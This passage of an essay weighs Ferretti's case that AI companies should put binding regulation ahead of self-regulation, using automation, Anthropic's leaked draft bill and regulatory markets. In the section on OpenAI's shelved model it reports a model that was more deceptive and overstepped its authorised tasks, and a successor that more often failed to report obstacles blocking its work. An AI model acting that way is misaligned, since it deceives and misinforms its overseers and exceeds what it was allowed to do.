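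Ferretti's evidence that declarations lose their force through repetition is rather thin. He relies on research about false alarms, such as tornado alerts, and on the history of self-regulation in the digital industry, including several failed initiatives that he admits he advised or joined. Neither shows that later declarations weakened earlier ones. But Ferretti does not need that claim. His argument requires only that promises without penalties leave incentives unchanged, which is true of even a single declaration.

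It is more awkward for Ferretti that governments are the ones making these promises. Within the EU, a joint board can press a reluctant national authority to act, but no comparable body oversees the signatories of the New Delhi Declaration. Internationally, then, there is no more reason to expect stable compliance from governments than from companies.

### Job losses that no firm can see

Ferretti's third claim, about efficiency, concerns cases where firms are all willing to do their part but still fail together because none knows enough about what the others are doing. His example is AI's effect on who gains and who loses from economic change.

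In his essay for the London School of Economics, Ferretti argues that some of the alarm about automation is unwarranted. When machines make one product cheaper, customers have more to spend on others, and the new demand creates work. He points out that more than a century of innovation has not brought us near a jobless society. But some people lose out with each change, so he wants governments to provide adequate unemployment benefits, retraining programmes and public investment in labour markets.

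The argument from history is incomplete because new demand creates jobs only if employers need people to meet it, and software that can do many kinds of office work might meet much of that demand instead. Even if Ferretti is too hopeful about new jobs, his case for government still holds, because larger job losses would need more coordination.

To add another illustration, suppose six insurers in one city each replace forty claims clerks with software and pay to retrain them as bookkeepers. The city now has 240 new bookkeepers but only sixty vacancies. Each insurer acted well on what it knew, yet most of the money was wasted. A public employment office that had seen all six plans could have steered most of the clerks towards other work. The insurers' trade association might have done so too, but it would not have known that the banks were about to let their own clerks go.

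The clerks are also easier to compensate, because their former employers know who they are. No one knows which graduates the insurers would have hired next year. Even if an insurer could identify them, compensating them would add a cost that its competitors avoided. A government can tax the gains from automation wherever they arise and pay benefits to anyone out of work.

Evidence from 2026 on young workers supports this worry, though researchers disagree about how much AI is responsible. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. According to *StatCan study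 finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

A single firm would miss the kind of loss seen in the French pattern, because a company that dismisses nobody but hires fewer beginners sees nothing wrong in its accounts. The change is visible only in national figures, which only a public body can readily collect from every employer. But the disagreement also shows the limits of pooled information. The French and Canadian institutions have far more data than any company, and they still do not give a government a clear answer about what AI has done.

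How much this matters depends on the policy. A government can pay unemployment benefits without knowing whether AI or a recession caused the job losses, because people without work need an income either way. But retraining requires someone to predict which occupations will still have openings in three years. Ferretti's argument from efficiency is therefore stronger for benefits than for retraining, where a government could repeat the insurers' mistake on a national scale.

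### When the weakness is in the institutions

Ferretti returns to these questions in *Value alignment without institutional change cannot prevent the societal risks* (2024), which examines value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems operate in ways that fit a society's values. He argues that in many cases AI reveals and amplifies an existing weakness in a society's institutions rather than creating a new problem, so the same technology will have different effects in societies with different basic structures. In these cases, better alignment cannot remove the risk unless the society also repairs the weakness, which may lie in an institution that seems unrelated to AI.

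Suppose the insurers' software handles claims accurately, treats customers fairly and does everything its designers and users want. A clerk who loses her job to it may also lose her health insurance in a country where people get it through their employer, while in a country with public health insurance she loses only her wages. This difference comes from how each country pays for medical care, not from a fault in the code that an engineer could correct.

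This strengthens the case for public institutions, since no software company can reform health insurance. But it also complicates the earlier article's conclusion that hard regulation is often the best instrument. The clerk needs a change in health policy, and perhaps a tax to pay for it. Stricter laws for AI companies might not help her at all. The automation case therefore supports giving governments the main responsibility, but it gives much less support to AI regulation in particular.

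Governments can themselves be the weak institution. Floridi mentions Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automation to recover supposed debts from welfare recipients. Its method of averaging incomes was unlawful, and the scheme caused severe distress to hundreds of thousands of people. Workers who lose their jobs to software depend on the same kind of benefits system. Ferretti's qualification "in principle" covers such failures, but anyone who wants governments to cushion the effects of automation has to consider whether governments' own automated systems are fit for the job.

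The 2024 argument also doesn't fit every harm from AI. If an AI assistant reveals one user's medical history to another, the fault is in the product, and its maker should fix it regardless of how good the surrounding institutions are. Ferretti allows for such exceptions by qualifying his claim with "in many cases."

### What firms know that regulators do not

Efficiency can also count against government regulation. The company that built a system usually knows best what data it used, where the system fails and what a repair would cost. Hadfield and Clark (2023) write in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to translate public demands into legal requirements. Gillian Hadfield had ties to OpenAI and Jack Clark to Anthropic, but both think that relying too much on self-regulation fails to make companies answer to democratic demands. They propose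 private regulators whose services companies would have to buy.

The objection has less force against the automation argument than against the privacy argument. An insurer knows its software better than any ministry does, but it can't work out from that knowledge how many clerks other insurers and banks will dismiss. The privacy argument involves technical questions, such as whether someone can extract personal records from a trained model, and a regulator who gets the answer wrong may ban a harmless practice or approve a dangerous one. A detailed rule can also go out of date quickly. Floridi wants more binding law but accepts that it may lock in a mistake while knowledge is uncertain and the technology is changing fast.

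Part of the answer is that a law need not prescribe the engineering. It can forbid a product to disclose personal records and let the company find the cheapest way to comply. The company then uses its better knowledge to meet a standard it did not choose.

The regulator still has to find out whether the product meets the standard, and the company holds much of the information this requires. Ferretti wants businesses to supply lawmakers with this kind of information. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre at the University of Toronto, warns in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that companies may offer their expertise in self-interested ways. Both firms in the privacy example would be better off under a rule that worked, at 50 each instead of 40, but either could gain another 10 by hiding its own neglect from the regulator. A duty to disclose, with penalties for lying, would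 help only if somebody outside the company could recognise a lie. The regulator therefore needs enough engineers of its own to judge whether a company's warning that a rule is unworkable is true.

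## What firms should do when regulation is missing

Even a regulator with enough engineers needs a law to enforce. Ferretti assumes a fair and capable government, but concedes that real governments often fall short, particularly on new technology. Some do not want to take responsibility for regulating it. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said on television that the companies building AI have a responsibility to make it safe. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, describes Johnson's position as leaving the matter to the companies and not to Congress. The division of moral labour makes justice the government's task, so if the government leaves that task to the companies, it may not get done.

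### Weak states and justice failure

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) raised the general problem in *Agents of Justice*. She observes that accounts of global justice tend to treat states as the primary agents, which work out what justice requires and enforce it, while everyone else contributes mainly by obeying. This doesn't work where a state is too weak or too unjust to play its part, and O'Neill wants us to look instead at what each agent is able to do. To add an example, suppose a mining company operates in a province with no working courts. It may be the only organisation there that can keep the river clean, and it would be odd for its managers to reply that clean water is a matter for the state.

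Unlike such a province, the United States has courts, inspectors and a nuclear regulator, so it could regulate AI if enough politicians agreed to. This affects companies' obligations, because politicians may still decide to regulate, and companies can help persuade them.

Ferretti uses the term "justice failures" for situations in which governments are unfair, absent or ineffective. Abraham Singer (2018) presents the concept in *Justice Failure* as a counterpart to market failure. He starts from Joseph Heath's "market failures approach" to business ethics, under which firms should pursue efficiency and leave equality to other institutions. Managers can justify ignoring inequality by pointing to the tax system only if that system actually corrects it.

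Ferretti argues that when institutions are missing, an AI company's first job is to help build them. Their absence does not by itself mean that managers should take over the government's work. In *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?*, Nien-hê Hsieh (2009) makes a similar argument about multinational companies. He argues that their duty not to cause harm makes them responsible for promoting well-ordered institutions in host countries that lack them.

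### Ferretti's ranking

On Justice Everywhere, Ferretti describes a "first-best strategy" with three tasks, which match his arguments from legitimacy, compliance and efficiency. Companies should work to improve governments' legitimacy when it is lacking. They should support the rapid adoption of binding legislation, so that the whole industry complies quickly. They should also collaborate with lawmakers and give them the information needed to update the rules. Self-regulation is the "second-best strategy", permissible only when the first-best strategy "is not possible".

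Some voluntary rules can serve the first-best strategy. Mathias Risse, the symposium's editor, gives the example of standards that companies develop voluntarily and that later become legally binding on everyone. In California, several AI developers had published their own safety protocols before any law required it. The state then passed SB 53. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, the bill would make the biggest AI companies disclose such protocols and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) notes.

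Such standards are what Floridi calls "iterative" rules. Ferretti's objection to self-regulation applies mainly to what Floridi calls "substitutive" rules, which stand in for law.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The draft came several years after Ferretti's article, but it is a good test of his ranking because a company tried to help write the law.

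*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. AI companies could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

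The bill would also preempt, or override, some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says SB 53 is one of them. Anthropic (2025) had endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, though it said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones.

Many safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House had introduced in July. The bill includes standards and licences for evaluators, whereas the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

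The court procedure drew as much criticism. According to Hashim, the judge would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Hashim does find the draft better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its rules on security inside AI companies and on automating AI research.

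Anthropic conceded some of these points. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the preemption wording "not precise enough". He promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators, in a longer reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He defended the court hearing as a guard against abuse, but agreed the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said the damage thresholds came from California law and it was probably time to reconsider them.

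On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a long post, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He accepted responsibility for two mistakes. His staff had made the text look like a complete bill, and its preemption clause was too broad. He said that Anthropic would support mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and powers to delay or stop a release on safety grounds. He also said that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed. A week earlier he had made another public appeal to Congress, which was received coldly outside the company, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

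Amodei also admitted that he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to get a bill passed. This is hard to reconcile with Ferretti's view that such help should be a company's ethical priority. It is also hard to reconcile with what a spokesperson told Politico in October, that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

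### Is this help or capture?

Anthropic can still say it did roughly what Ferretti asks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, some congressional offices had requested the legislative text. The company wanted binding rules, and it knows a lot about the models they would cover.

The worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry influences a law, or the agency that enforces it, to its own advantage. Mowshowitz thinks the draft's limits on blocking models look like a choice to put business interests first. EconoTimes reports that some people on social media also suspected Anthropic of a strategy that would disadvantage open-source competitors.

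Amodei rejects the charge of regulatory capture. He says capture happens in some industries, but the way critics apply the idea to AI regulation makes almost no sense. He also argues that an agency that can block any model at will may become lenient and careless about what it approves, because it never has to justify itself. An agency that has to convince a judge must do its work properly, so requiring this may make regulation stricter in practice, even though it sounds like a weaker rule.

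This could be true, though Amodei gives no example of such an agency, and it supports judicial review in general more than the version in the draft. A law could let the Commerce Department stop a model at once and justify the order in court afterwards, as Mowshowitz wants. Amodei's argument is also not a reason for the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it.

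Pierre-Yves Néron (2016) asks more generally which dealings between companies and regulators are permissible. In *Rethinking the Ethics of Corporate Political Activities in a Post-Citizens United Era*, he examines what he calls a "normative presumption of legitimacy" in favour of corporate political activity and identifies three strategies for criticising it. His subtitle includes political equality, corporate citizenship and market failures.

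Anthropic's draft legislation raises questions of both political equality and market failure. A company that can give a member of Congress a fully drafted bill has influence that almost no voter has, even if its intentions are good. And if a rule mainly raises costs for the company's rivals, the company profits from a defect in politics rather than from a better product.

Ferretti especially needs to answer these points because he makes political activity a company's first ethical duty. A company that accepts his view has a respectable reason to lobby more. But if every large AI company did so, ordinary citizens would have less say, and this would damage the government's legitimacy, which Ferretti wants companies to improve.

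Amodei's account of an earlier bill illustrates the problem. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required safety testing for many of the most advanced models. Anthropic helped to secure amendments and then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), but the governor vetoed it. In the post translated by 凤凰网科技, Amodei says the bill was almost certain to fail unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. That may have been a reason to compromise, as he suggests. But if he is right, the companies had something close to a veto over a law meant to restrain them, which is itself a justice failure. A compromise that satisfied them might have produced a useful law without making the procedure any fairer.

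So helping to write the law can fulfil the duty Ferretti describes, but it matters how a company does it. Anthropic showed its draft to a few offices in confidence, and most of the people it would affect could examine it only because someone leaked it. Within days of the leak, the company had promised to change the preemption clause. A company that wants to inform lawmakers can publish its proposals from the start, along with the evidence for them and what it stands to gain. Congress can also reject Anthropic's draft, which is an important difference from Meta's content rules, but this protects the public only if legislators have other sources of advice.

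Ferretti asks companies to help build "adequate" regulation, and the draft only partly meets that standard. It gave Congress usable ideas about security and automated research, but if Calvin is right, it would also have taken away some existing means of stopping a dangerous model. A law that leaves the public less protected than before is not adequate, even if it is binding.

### OpenAI's shelved model and the meaning of "priority"

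Around the same time, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, provided an example of self-regulation when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

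A literal reading of Ferretti's ranking seems to make this decision impermissible, which would be absurd. The law could still be improved in September 2026, despite what Johnson said on television, since the FRONTIER Act was before Congress and several states were legislating. If self-regulation is permissible only when the first-best strategy is impossible, OpenAI should apparently have lobbied for a law and released the model in the meantime.

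Ferretti writes that businesses seem to have "no choice but to self-regulate" until governments update the rules, so he cannot mean that they should wait for regulation before acting. *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn* combines better decision-making inside organisations with binding law, without requiring either to come first. Whether a company should pursue both at once depends on what "priority" for government regulation means.

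If putting regulation first meant order in time, a company would have to finish its work on legislation, which can take years, before it repaired a dangerous product. Defining it as the larger share of effort is not much better, because testing a model may take hundreds of engineers while a good submission to a committee takes a few people. Spending more on lobbying would not make a company more ethical, and for the reasons Néron's work suggests, it might make the company less ethical.

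The most defensible reading is that public regulation takes precedence over self-regulation when the two conflict. A company may test its models, withhold them and write internal rules. But it may not use those rules as an argument against a law, or keep test results from legislators because they would embarrass it. It also should not support a weak federal law to escape a stronger state one. This reading is a reconstruction, since Ferretti does not choose between the three meanings in his summary. It keeps his main point without forbidding what OpenAI did.

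On this reading, OpenAI did well to shelve the model but still had a duty to do more. It could tell lawmakers which tests the model had failed and support a law requiring every developer to run them. Otherwise, shelving the model protects people only from that model, and competitors remain free to release one just as bad. Johnson could even cite the decision as proof that companies need no law.

OpenAI also continued to judge its own models. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new model took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. That trade-off may have been acceptable, but OpenAI didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to it.

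A company can also change its own standards when they become expensive, as happened in the privacy fine example. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* describes such a change at a company with a reputation for caution. In it, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety". Her phrase is unkind, and a company may have good reasons to revise a policy, but Anthropic's users had no say in either version.

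### Regulatory markets as a middle course

Hadfield and Clark propose a way to use private expertise without letting companies set their own goals. The government first sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate. It then licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it and requires AI companies to buy services from one of them. The private regulators write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete with each other to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks the results and can withdraw a licence. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the first version of the proposal, identifies the government's control over outcomes as a key difference from self-regulation.

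Suppose a government allows AI assistants no more than one leak of medical records a year for every million users (the figures are invented). One private regulator inspects its clients' code. Another hires hackers to attack their products. A third is cheap because it hardly checks its clients' products, so many companies choose it. If its clients then have five leaks a year for every million users, the government takes away the regulator's licence, and its clients have to find a stricter one.

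This arrangement addresses much of Ferretti's argument, because an elected government sets the limit, every company has to comply, and people with technical knowledge choose the methods. It works less well where the public disagrees about the goal. If the law required only that hiring software be "fair", each private regulator would have to decide what fairness meant, and it would have no better claim to decide that than the company that made the software.

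The licence matters most, and Anthropic's draft left it out. Under the draft, companies could pay evaluators who had certified themselves, and Hashim notes that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, so the cheap regulator in the example would have stayed in business. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, had argued for licences years earlier.

Even a licensed market has trouble with the dangers the draft was meant to address. A government can compare private regulators by how many records their clients leak, but engineered pandemics are too rare for such a comparison, and a negligent regulator's clients might go ten years without causing one. To catch that regulator, the government would have to examine its tests, which takes the same scarce engineers that ordinary regulation requires. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances, and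 rare catastrophes seem to be among the hardest cases.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) places the proposal within a range of policies, from complete self-governance to government mandates with penalties. The proposal belongs with Ferretti's first-best strategy, because only a government can make the purchase compulsory. A company that hires an auditor voluntarily can dismiss it if it dislikes the findings. An AI company that wants a regulatory market therefore has to persuade a legislature to create one.
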